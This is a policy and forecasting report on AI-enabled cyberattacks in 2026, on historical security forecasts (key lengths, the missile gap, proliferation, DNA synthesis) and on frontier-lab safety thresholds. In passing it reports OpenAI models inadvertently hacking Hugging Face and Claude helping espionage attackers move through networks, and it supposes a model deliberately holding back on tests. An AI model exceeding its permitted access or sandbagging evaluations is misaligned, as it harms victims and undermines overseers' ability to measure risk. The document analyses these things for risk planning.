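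The most recent warning came from the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), which announced on 5 December 2026 that attackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns against organisations around the world since at least October. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, notes that the FBI named no victims or culprits. The FBI used the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because an executive order requires it, so the term does not indicate how capable the attackers' models were. Another US agency has said it responded to "numerous" such attacks, without giving a figure.

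The FBI's main example is a tool called ARTEX, which it calls part of "a broader shift" towards largely automated attacks (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). According to a November FBI advisory, one campaign stole the personal data of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions (IBTimes UK, 2026, *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks*). Another tried to enter more than 2,250 customer systems, but that figure doesn't show how many it entered. Amazon watched ARTEX agents attack decoy systems but could not verify the successes that the agents reported elsewhere.

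Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets* links the December warning to breaches of an unclassified CIA system, an FBI database and the Agriculture Department. Citing The New York Times, it says officials increasingly suspect that hackers affiliated with China used ARTEX to carry out the breaches. The US agencies have not publicly confirmed this, and China denies it.

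The British, Japanese and American reports all point to a rise in attacks in autumn 2026. The British and American reports are not fully independent, because both agencies were watching the same tool, and the Japanese figures don't identify AI use. It still seems very likely that AI-assisted attacks increased. How much extra damage they did is unknown, because none of the reports estimates how many of the same organisations would have been attacked without AI.

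### Adoption, and who adopts first

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who explained the GPT-4 prime-number result, also give a general reason why harm may not closely follow capability. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that a better model has little effect until someone builds a useful product with it and many people change how they work. They compare AI with electricity, which took decades to transform manufacturing because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and working methods around it. They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous.

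They apply similar reasoning to misuse. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the sender is a salesman or a fraudster, so they argue that the main defences should be outside the model, such as filters that catch fraudulent emails whoever wrote them. They also argue that automated tools for finding software flaws have tended to help defenders, who can use them to check a program before releasing it.

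Much of what happened in 2026 fits this account. GPT-5.5 went on general sale with hacking skills well ahead of the trend, and no catastrophe followed. When attacks did rise, frontier models seem to have had little to do with it. The NCSC found that attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses, and that good ordinary security would have prevented nearly everything it saw. techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026) likewise reports that, according to the agency's annual review, none of the AI use observed in real attacks had enabled a new class of attack. The change in the autumn was that somebody had packaged existing models into free tools that people with little expertise could run.

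The speed of adoption fits less well, because malicious groups took up ARTEX within months. According to the FBI, malicious use had begun by August 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that by mid-November both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it, and that a firm called Infrawatch had found 10,848 services running tools of this type. Many of these services may belong to legitimate testers, so the figure is not a count of attackers.

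The usual reasons for slow adoption apply poorly to criminals. A hospital has to test a new system, train its staff and answer for any mistakes, whereas an attacker whose tool fails 95 times out of 100 can still profit from the other five. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that careful institutions adopt AI slowly, defenders will probably adopt it more slowly than attackers. An NCSC official has similarly said that AI will probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences aren't yet mature enough to rely on.

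Their account therefore seems right that test scores alone don't determine harm, but it is less reassuring about timing than it first appears. Scores can rise for a year with little visible effect, and then harm can rise within weeks once someone releases a convenient tool. A planner who waited for incident figures to rise would have had almost no time to prepare in autumn 2026.

GitHub, which hosted ARTEX, removed the original on 8 October, but copies and a commercial edition continued to circulate. A harness like ARTEX is as hard to recall as open weights. Reducing the available capability by withdrawing the best closed models could have hindered attackers who connected ARTEX to commercial services from OpenAI or Anthropic, but not those who ran it with open models.

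### When defenders find the flaws first

Net capability can fall even while every model improves, because an attacker can't use a flaw that the software's maker has already repaired.

Repairing flaws doesn't necessarily mean fewer breaches. The expected number of breaches is roughly

$$B = N \times p$$

where $N$ is the number of attempts and $p$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a month and 5% succeed, giving 50 breaches. AI then makes attempts so cheap that they rise to 5,000, while patching cuts the success rate to 2%. An attacker's chance against a typical target has fallen by more than half, but there are now 100 breaches a month. A rise in incidents like that of autumn 2026 is therefore compatible with a fall in what an attacker can do to any one organisation.

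Patching lowers $p$ only if someone finds the flaw, the maker releases a fix, and users install it. There is good evidence that the first two steps are happening. Besides the surge that Epoch AI recorded, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The volunteers and companies who maintain the Linux kernel had fixed more than a thousand in one month. The British government tried AI on its own networks in DROMOS, planned as a four-week pilot, and found hundreds of possible security problems, some of them critical.

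Slow installation of fixes is the weak point. The NCSC says that even state-linked hackers often got in through flaws that victims had been slow to patch, although a fix already existed. A thousand fixes a month do not help a hospital that updates its software once a year, and they may leave it worse off if attackers study the published fixes. techUK's summary of the annual review adds that manual patching cannot keep up with machines that find flaws so quickly. The NCSC expects well-resourced organisations to gain most from AI in defence, while those with old technology fall behind and become more attractive targets. Net capability could then fall against a large bank and rise against a small clinic in the same year, so an average across the two would be a poor guide to either.

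At the start of November, experts had seen no rise in the exploitation of software flaws to match the surge in discoveries. Defenders may have been repairing most flaws before attackers could use them, or attackers may simply not have started using them yet. Only a few weeks later, the NCSC reported a marked rise in attacks. The two reports don't conflict. Infosecurity Magazine explains that the new tools mostly targeted leaked or default passwords and careless settings, which software updates don't fix, rather than flaws in the code. Defenders may have been repairing code while attackers got in through passwords and settings.

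Curl is probably the clearest case of net capability falling. Its maintainers had searched and repaired the code so thoroughly that Mythos Preview, one of the strongest hacking models in the world, found only one minor flaw. An attacker with the same model would presumably have found little more. But few programs get that much attention, and a later model might find something that Mythos Preview missed.

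Most of the benchmarks behind Epoch AI's index can't detect this kind of change, because they use a fixed set of old flaws, and only one deals explicitly with defence. Testers could measure it by running the same model against the current version of the same programs every six months, with the same budget each time. If the model found fewer usable flaws each time, net capability would be falling for an attacker with that model. An open-weight model would suit this test well because the testers could keep an unchanged copy.

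## How earlier security plans based on trends turned out

Security planners extrapolated trends long before they worried about AI, and enough time has passed to check some of their forecasts. A forecast that turned out wrong may still have been worth acting on, either because preparing for it cost little or because the warning led people to prevent what it described.

### Choosing a key length for 2026

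A company that encrypts a document today may need to keep it secret for twenty years, so the key has to withstand future computers. *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes* (Lenstra and Verheul, 2001) gave businesses a way to choose a key size for any year up to 2050.

Their rule is simplest for symmetric encryption, in which sender and receiver share one secret key. An attacker with no better method has to try the possible keys one by one, and each extra bit doubles their number. Every time attackers' computing power doubles, defenders therefore need one more bit. Lenstra and Verheul started from DES, an American standard with a 56-bit key, and assumed that it was good enough for business until 1982. They then assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 18 months, which adds 12/18 of a bit a year, and that attackers' budgets double every ten years, which adds another tenth. The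 key length for year $y$ is

$$b(y) = 56 + (y - 1982)\left(\tfrac{12}{18} + \tfrac{1}{10}\right) \approx 56 + 0.77\,(y - 1982)$$

This gives 69.8 bits for 2000 and 85.1 for 2020, which their table rounds up to 70 and 86. For 2026 it gives 89.7, which rounds up to 90.

Hardly anyone needed such a precise answer. AES, the standard that replaced DES, has keys of at least 128 bits, a length the rule doesn't require until about 2075. The extra bits add very little computing time, so businesses could adopt AES and stop worrying about the exact trend.

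RSA, the best-known public-key system, is a better test of the forecast because its keys are more expensive to lengthen. An RSA key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who can find the primes can break it. The best published method, the number field sieve, takes time roughly proportional to

$$L(n) = \exp\left(1.923\,(\ln n)^{1/3}(\ln \ln n)^{2/3}\right)$$

for a number $n$. Factoring methods had been improving for decades, so Lenstra and Verheul added a third trend, in which better mathematics halves the work every 18 months. Attackers then gain about 1.43 doublings a year, and the recommended RSA key grows from 952 bits in 2000 to 2,236 in 2026.

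Public factoring records show how far attackers have actually got. The third column interpolates between years in the paper's table where necessary.

| Size factored | Year of the record | Last year the paper accepts that size | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 bits | 1999 | 1986 | 13 years |
| 768 bits | 2009 | 1994 | 15 years |
| 829 bits | 2020 | 1996 | 24 years |
| 896 bits | 2026 | 1998 | 28 years |

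Lenstra and Verheul wanted a gap because they assumed that secret work was years ahead of published work. The gap would have stayed roughly constant if their growth rates had been right, but it has doubled. They expected attackers' power to double almost 39 times from 1999 to 2026. By the formula, the public record's rise from 512 to 896 bits required only about 18 doublings. At the expected pace, the record would now be around 1,500 bits.

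The mathematics seems to have advanced most slowly. Every record in the table used the number field sieve. The 829-bit number took the equivalent of 2,700 years on one processor core, according to *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020). In September 2026 AI helped engineers move the software to graphics chips. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* puts the cost of factoring an 862-bit number at about $414,000, with the most expensive step at roughly a tenth of its earlier cost. Later that month an Anthropic engineer factored the 896-bit number in ten days, but he reported no significant speed-up in the algorithm (Rzeczpospolita, *RSA-2048 złamane przez AI?*). Secret programmes may have done better than these public records.

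Overestimating attackers' progress meant using longer keys than necessary, which slowed encryption. Lenstra and Verheul calculated that RSA keys three times as long would be 9 to 27 times slower to use, though they expected faster processors to make up for most of the slowdown. Underestimating attackers' progress would have exposed people's secrets, so it was better to forecast too much progress than too little.

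### What the smooth curve left out

Lenstra and Verheul warned that their forecast could fail because "a single bright idea" might make a popular system much weaker, as had happened to a whole family of systems in the 1980s. They also left out quantum computers, which use quantum physics to do some calculations far faster than ordinary machines, because it was unclear whether anyone could build a large one.

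Their remedy of gradually lengthening keys would also fail against a large quantum computer. By the formula above, doubling an RSA key from 2,048 to 4,096 bits makes it nearly a trillion times harder to break with the number field sieve. With Shor's algorithm, the quantum method for factoring, the longer key is only about eight times harder to break.

There is also no good trend for predicting when a quantum computer will be able to break a 2,048-bit key. Chip.pl's *Szyfrowanie bankowe może paść w 90 minut?* (2026) collects estimates of how many qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, this would take. The estimates fell from 20 million in 2019 to under a million in 2025 and 22,593 in 2026. They assume different designs and error rates, so the drop doesn't show that quantum computers became almost a thousand times better. The latest estimate also comes from a company, Alice & Bob, that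 has an interest in promoting its own design.

In December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found unexpected weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses had always been there. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are encryption methods designed to resist quantum computers. The companies are keeping the details secret, so outsiders can't tell how much easier an attack has become.

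The only hint about which systems are involved comes from Zvi's timeline in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. It records that Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they were moving away from P-256, a widely used system based on 256-bit elliptic curves. Lenstra and Verheul assumed by default that attacks on well-chosen elliptic curves would not improve. They also gave a pessimistic column, in which the work needed for an attack halves every 18 months, but even there 256-bit keys are acceptable until 2044. If P-256 is one of the weakened systems, planners using either column would have had no warning, although Lenstra and Verheul did say that any new insight against elliptic curves might prove fatal.

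A human discovery in September 2026 shows how large such a jump can be. Researchers in California and France found a new attack on "textbook" RSA, a bare form of the system that most websites don't use. Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* reports that it cuts the work for a 2,048-bit key from $2^{112}$ steps to $2^{90}$. This halves the work 22 times at once, which would take 33 years at the rate Lenstra and Verheul assumed. The attacker must first query the key billions of times, so many services could detect and block the attack.

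Defenders feared quantum computers and had already begun replacing the vulnerable systems, so they were better prepared for the AI findings than these forecasts suggest. About 70% of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection, according to WSOC-TV's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems*. The new standards use different mathematics, so they also avoid the weaknesses that AI found, which the planners had not foreseen.

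The findings mainly changed the timetable for upgrading encryption. The Free Press Journal's *NSA Urges Faster Shift To Post-Quantum Cryptography Amid AI-Driven Encryption Concerns* reports that an executive order had already moved the US federal deadline from 2035 to 2030. After the December warning, the internet company Cloudflare moved its own deadline from 2029 to 2027, and OpenAI and Anthropic now aim for the first half of 2027. But upgrading can't protect messages that someone has already copied. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the US National Security Agency warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted data to read later. For secrets that have to last decades, the harm from upgrading late may already be unavoidable.

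The replacements could have weaknesses too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme that no production system yet used. In November the company said it had become somewhat less confident that the mathematics behind two adopted standards would remain secure in the long term, though it had no practical attack on either. The NSA now advises agencies that being able to replace their cryptography matters as much as its strength.

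### The missile gap

In the late 1950s American planners overestimated the Soviet missile force, and the mistake was expensive. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik that October. American intelligence agencies soon estimated that the Soviets could have as many as 500 such missiles in the early 1960s, far more than the United States expected to have itself. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960.

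By September 1961, after satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, the official estimate was 10 to 25 Soviet missile launchers, and the United States was ahead. Analysts had calculated how many missiles Soviet factories could produce if the government made them a priority, and readers took the result as a prediction. But the first Soviet missile was so cumbersome that the government deployed only a handful and waited for better designs. Similarly, a test that shows what an AI model could do for an attacker doesn't show how many attackers will use it.

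The predicted missile gap helped to justify an American build-up that reached 1,000 Minuteman missiles, though it was not the only reason. In a 1967 speech Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said that the country would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans. He also described how each side's preparations drove the other's. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. The mistaken forecast of a Soviet lead probably helped to bring this one about, though Soviet leaders had other motives, including their retreat in the Cuban missile crisis.

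### Fifteen to twenty-five nuclear states

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, Kennedy told reporters that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear-armed nations. By the end of the 1970s, six countries had tested a nuclear device, and Israel was widely believed to have the bomb. Today nine countries have nuclear weapons.

Kennedy meant his warning to help prevent the outcome it described. He gave it while arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, and said it described what might happen if such efforts failed. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a partial ban that August. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968, and in the 1970s American pressure helped to stop nuclear weapons programmes in South Korea and Taiwan. At least some of these efforts very likely made a difference.

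But the forecast was probably also too high because it assumed that countries that could build a bomb would do so. Some gave up their programmes because of the expense, or because they trusted an ally to protect them. Nobody knows how much of the shortfall in nuclear states was due to this mistaken assumption and how much to treaties and inspections. Those measures were worthwhile either way, because the burden they impose is small compared with the harm of a nuclear war.

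In December 2008, a commission set up by the US Congress and led by the former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent judged that, without decisive and urgent action, terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013. The commission was concerned mainly with nuclear and biological weapons, and thought a biological attack was more likely than a nuclear one. No such attack with mass casualties took place. In 2013 someone posted letters containing the poison ricin to American politicians, but they killed nobody. Western states and most independent investigators attributed the large sarin attack in Syria that year to a government rather than terrorists.

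The forecast may have meant a probability of little more than 50%, so one miss is weak evidence against it. The commission could also argue that its warning had worked, but that is hard to argue after its January 2010 report card, which gave the US government an F for its ability to respond quickly to a biological attack. If the decisive action never came, the more likely explanation is that the danger was smaller than the commission thought, or that the world was lucky.

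### The falling price of DNA

The fear of biological attack rested partly on a price trend. In 2003 Rob Carlson, who studies the biotechnology industry, published curves suggesting that DNA synthesis (making DNA to order from a written sequence) was improving about as fast as computer chips. American researchers had already made poliovirus from mail-order DNA in 2002. In 2018 a Canadian team described making horsepox, a relative of smallpox, for around $100,000. People who feared an attack argued that if the price kept falling, a small group would soon be able to afford a biological weapon.

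The price did keep falling, from around $10 per letter of a synthetic gene in 2000 to under 10 cents by the late 2010s. No known attacker has used synthetic DNA to make a weapon. The argument didn't include a date, so it can't be judged wrong the way the 2008 forecast can, but the falling price has been a poor predictor of attacks.

Kathleen Vogel and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who study weapons programmes, argue that DNA was never the main obstacle. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attempt costs $20,000 in DNA and $480,000 in skilled work, equipment and failed batches. If DNA becomes a hundred times cheaper, the total falls by only about 4%, and the remaining obstacle is mostly tacit knowledge.

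The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo supports their view. It had money and trained scientists, but its attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin in the early 1990s caused no known deaths. It killed people with sarin, a chemical weapon. The anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people in the United States, also support this view. The FBI concluded that they came from an army scientist who had worked with anthrax for many years.

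This is good evidence about the past, but skill can also become easier to obtain when companies sell ready-made kits, laboratories accept contract work or an AI model corrects a beginner's mistakes. The trial by Hong and colleagues was too small to settle whether mid-2025 models helped beginners in this way. It is also possible that few groups have seriously tried. A planner should track the cost of the whole attempt, including skill, and not only the cost of DNA, which is the easiest part to chart.

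The forecast did lead to one inexpensive precaution. Leading synthesis companies agreed in 2009 to check orders against the sequences of dangerous organisms, and the US government issued guidance on screening the following year. Nobody knows whether screening has stopped an attack.

### Two British forecasts about AI

The NCSC has published two forecasts of how AI would affect hacking. *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, from January 2024, covers two years, and *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* followed in May 2025. Both use a fixed scale on which "almost certain" means at least 95%, "highly likely" 80% to 90%, "unlikely" 25% to 35%, and a "remote chance" at most 5%.

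| Made in | Forecast | Record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AI will almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks | Probably right, though no count isolates AI's share |
| 2024 | The threat to 2025 will come from better versions of existing methods | Right, and still largely true in late 2026 |
| 2024 | Advanced uses are unlikely before 2025 | Right, as far as anyone knows |
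| 2024 | AI will give even capable states minimal help in moving through a victim's network | Too low |
| 2024 | Capable groups will almost certainly sell AI hacking tools | Right, but the tool behind much of the 2026 alarm was free |
| 2025 | Finding and exploiting software flaws will highly likely be the most important development | Right about capability, less so about the autumn's attacks |
| 2025 | In the near term, only highly capable states will get the full benefit of AI in advanced attacks | Probably too narrow |
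| 2025 | Criminals will highly likely adapt security-testing tools and so help novices | Right |
| 2025 | Fully automated advanced attacks are unlikely to 2027 | In doubt |
| 2025 | There is a remote chance that everyone will have AI for defence by 2027 | Holding so far |
| 2025 | Technical surprise is likely | Right |

The NCSC predicted the kind of change well. Its 2025 account of criminals adapting security-testing tools is close to what happened with ARTEX a year later. It was less accurate about how much AI would do and who would have it. In the espionage campaign of September 2025, within the two years covered by the first forecast, Claude helped the attackers move through their victims' networks, a task for which the NCSC had expected AI to provide minimal help. The 2025 forecast linked the discovery of unknown flaws to skilled groups that could adapt models or build their own, but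 by spring 2026 anyone could buy access to GPT-5.5.

The NCSC's forecast about full automation is the hardest to judge. People still chose the targets and approved important steps in the 2025 campaign, and the attacks on passwords and settings in autumn 2026 hardly count as advanced. But in July 2026, OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked the AI company Hugging Face (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). This isn't the event the NCSC described, because nobody had set out to attack the company, but it undermines the NCSC's reasoning that skilled people would need to stay involved.

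Even a clear failure on that line would prove little. The Brier score, a common way to mark forecasts, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 30% scores 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it doesn't. Only an average over many forecasts can show whether the NCSC's "unlikely" events happen about 30% of the time. Most of the lines in the table are also too vague to score. "Technical surprise is likely", for example, would be hard to get wrong in any two-year period. The 2024 assessment also says that a rise in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks will show that attackers have harnessed AI, but it doesn't establish that AI would be the cause.

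The forecasts that missed mostly underestimated the pace of AI progress, unlike the missile gap, which was an overestimate. One reason is that the trend sped up, as the AI Security Institute's revised doubling times show. The 2024 assessment had assumed no breakthrough in transformative AI and recommended keeping that assumption under review. An organisation that expected only states to have the best tools until 2027 could have been a year or more behind.

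Later warnings had shorter deadlines. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that on 27 August 2026 more than 100 companies said organisations had only months to prepare. The NCSC dates the rise in AI-assisted attacks to September. Some of those companies sell the defences they were recommending, but if anything they overestimated how much time organisations had.

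It's unclear whether the NCSC's forecasts changed anything. In its 2025 assessment, the NCSC told organisations to look after passwords and other basic security. Attackers got in through weaknesses in those same basics the next year, so many victims can't have acted on the advice. But an organisation that did act and kept attackers out would not appear in any count of incidents.

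## How security policies use trends, and when they should

A security policy must specify what triggers its safeguards. The trigger can be a measured level of capability, a projection of when that level will arrive, or an inability to rule out the worst case. Governments and AI companies currently use all three, sometimes in the same document. They give much less guidance on when an organisation could relax its safeguards because capability or risk had fallen.

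### Warnings from the security agencies

*The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), the Five Eyes cyber security agencies' joint statement of June, relies on a projection that frontier models would exceed industry's expectations within months. The agencies gave no doubling time and named no level of capability that would call for action. They told organisations to disconnect systems that don't need outside access, install fixes faster, deal with unsupported software, tighten control of accounts and rehearse for a breach. They acknowledged that none of these actions was new.

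British ministers had written to businesses in similar terms that April. Eastern Eye's *3 steps businesses must take to avoid AI cyberattacks* reports the letter alongside AISI's estimate that AI hacking ability was doubling about twice as fast as before. The ministers wanted company boards to take responsibility for security, obtain a government-backed certificate for basic protections and sign up for a free warning service. A business would take the same steps at either doubling time, but the trend is a reason to take them sooner.

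The next British warning was based on a measurement. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network with strong protections and no deliberately planted way in. According to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, a Romanian news report, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median cost of a successful run as $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

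AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was watching the network or responding to the attack. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The result is strong evidence that latent capability has risen, but much weaker evidence about how a break-in would go at a company with an alert security team.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, gave the official response the same day in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he accepted the test doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks without human help. He advised organisations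 to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

Haigh also projected that open models comparable to GPT-6 Astra would arrive during 2027, because open models trail the frontier in hacking by four to six months. Astra came out in September 2026, so that lag would put an equivalent between January and March 2027. Restrictions on Chinese access to chips could delay it, so allowing the whole year seems sensible.

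A month earlier, the NCSC had forecast an actual attack by a specific date. The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* reports that the agency thought it highly likely (80% to 90% on its scale) that ransomware using AI-powered malware would hit critical infrastructure by 2028. An organisation can use a forecast like that to decide how much to spend, though it still has to estimate its own share of the risk.

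### A secret threshold in the United States

US Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, depends partly on measurement. It directs officials to build a classified set of hacking tests, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models score highly enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then voluntarily let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before they give it to other trusted partners. Another part of the order gave agencies 30 days to prioritise defending their own networks, whatever the tests showed.

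The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies several ways the scheme could miss a dangerous model. A large developer could decline to take part, officials could define covered models too narrowly, or the review could be too short. Outsiders can't check whether the definition is too narrow. The administration finalised its framework by the beginning of August but had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

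*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, August 2026) proposes borrowing from export controls, where officials have long published the encryption key length or processor speed at which the rules apply but kept their assessment methods secret. This seems right for AI too, because officials could publish the level of ability that triggers a review without revealing test questions that developers could train on.

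The order has no procedure for removing a model from the list, although officials could raise the threshold as defences improved. It also states that its review scheme doesn't authorise compulsory licensing. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a separate law to force Fable 5's withdrawal. A company that read only the voluntary framework would have badly misjudged what the government was prepared to do.

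### A European duty to forecast

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is unusual in making developers forecast. The code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed. Each company defines tiers of risk, mostly in terms of what a model can do, including at least one tier that its models haven't reached. It must then estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must state its assumptions and uncertainties.

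Whether a given model is acceptable still depends mainly on measuring its capabilities, with a safety margin for weak tests, failing safeguards and abilities users discover after release. A capability forecast lets a company and its regulator see whether the safeguards for the next tier will be ready in time. Forecasts would be more useful if companies published their old ones with the outcomes, since past errors would show how much margin the next forecast needs.

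The code does let companies drop one important protection, securing a model's weights against theft, if the model is less capable than one that anybody can download. This exemption is reasonable because a thief would gain little. It assumes that the downloadable model will remain available, which is one of the safer assumptions about AI capability.

### What the companies have promised

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has four capability thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that might sabotage important work, and one concerns the automation of research. None is specifically about hacking, even though Anthropic's most prominent restriction of a model was a response to hacking ability.

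The research threshold mixes measurement and projection. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost, or if the company observes *or expects* AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. Doubling means fitting two years of progress into one. If computing power and efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, ordinary progress is ninefold a year, and doubled progress is $9^2 = 81$-fold.

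*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic told the US financial regulator that it had met the threshold. It based the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on its current models. This avoided the dispute that a purely measured threshold would have caused, because METR's estimate of the company's speed-up ranged from less than double to more than double. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, the company also admitted that it had not always noticed a major acceleration straight away and might not in future.

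Anthropic's 2023 policy called for tests with a sixfold buffer, so that a model that passed would need about six times as much effective computing (computing adjusted for better algorithms) before it became dangerous. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some of its tests weren't designed to establish this buffer, because its techniques couldn't predict one with confidence. The October 2024 version of the policy replaced the number with informal estimates of how further development would change the results. Dropping a falsely precise number was honest, but it made it harder for outsiders to tell whether the company's safety margin was small.

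Anthropic's policy promises that its protections against chemical and biological misuse will stay at least as robust as they are now, but its promise to stop development has weakened. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before the next level. Under the current policy, Anthropic would delay as needed if it had a clear lead in highly capable models, but only for as long as it believed it had that lead.

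The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main capability levels, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. For hacking, a model is Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. OpenAI has judged that both Astra models reach Critical, and according to CursDeGuvernare, the Zero Energy result supports that judgement.

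OpenAI also acted on a possible worst case in July 2025, when it applied its High safeguards for biology to ChatGPT agent, a product that can browse the web and use software. It did so without definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI's framework lets it lower its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without similar safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall danger.

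Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, as revised in September 2025, puts an alert below each of its critical capability levels. The alert is supposed to go off when a model might reach the critical level before the next round of testing. Gemini 2.5 Pro set off the alert for hacking in 2025 without reaching the critical level, and the company sped up its work on safeguards. Google DeepMind can change the recommended protections as it learns more about the risks. It could therefore relax them, but it sets no test for when to do that.

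| Policy | What triggers action | When safeguards could be relaxed |
|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes statement | A projection without a number | No condition given |
| NCSC, December 2026 | A measured result, plus a projection for open models | No condition given |
| Executive Order 14409 | A measured level, kept secret | Officials could raise the threshold |
| EU code | A measured tier with a margin, plus a forecast of the next | Security duties end if a better model is downloadable |
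| Anthropic | Judged capability, or an expected doubling of progress | Weapons safeguards stay; a delay can end if the lead does |
| OpenAI | A measured level, or failure to rule it out | If a rival releases a similar system without safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | A measured level, with an earlier alert | If understanding of the risk changes |

When these policies state a reason for relaxing their requirements, it is usually that a rival's model, or a free one, would give an attacker the same help anyway. That can be a fair account of what one company's restraint achieves, but the danger to everyone else is then as high as before or higher. None of the policies has a clear procedure for relaxing requirements when better defences have made an ability less harmful.

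### When the warning signs don't appear

Measured thresholds work only if the measurements give some warning. In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote that developers who use today's tests to forecast future dangers assume that a dangerous ability has simpler precursors, that those precursors must appear first, and that testers will notice them. They argued that developers can't currently justify many such assumptions. They wanted regulators to make developers state and defend them, and to halt development where the defence was inadequate.

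Zero Energy gives the objection some support. One model failed every attempt and a later one succeeded every time, which is the kind of jump that Google DeepMind's continuity assumption treats as a problem. AISI's forecasts were also too low throughout 2026, although it kept raising them. Zero Energy took experts five months to build, and Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as having expected it to remain a challenge for much longer.

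One reply is that a sudden jump in a score can hide a steady improvement. Suppose an attack needs 30 steps and a model must get every one right. If it succeeds at each step independently with probability $q$, it completes the attack with probability $q^{30}$.

$$0.90^{30} \approx 0.04 \qquad 0.99^{30} \approx 0.74$$

The weaker model would fail a dozen attempts in a row about 59% of the time, and testers might well conclude that it couldn't do the task. If they had scored each step, they would have seen a 90% success rate and known that the danger was near. So part of the answer to Barnett and Thiergart is to record partial progress. That doesn't help if no earlier model could do the missing step, or if a model deliberately holds back.

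An easier test had also given an earlier warning. Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network in April, five months before GPT-6 Astra came out. Anyone who inferred that harder networks would follow was right, but five months is little time for an organisation that has to replace its equipment.

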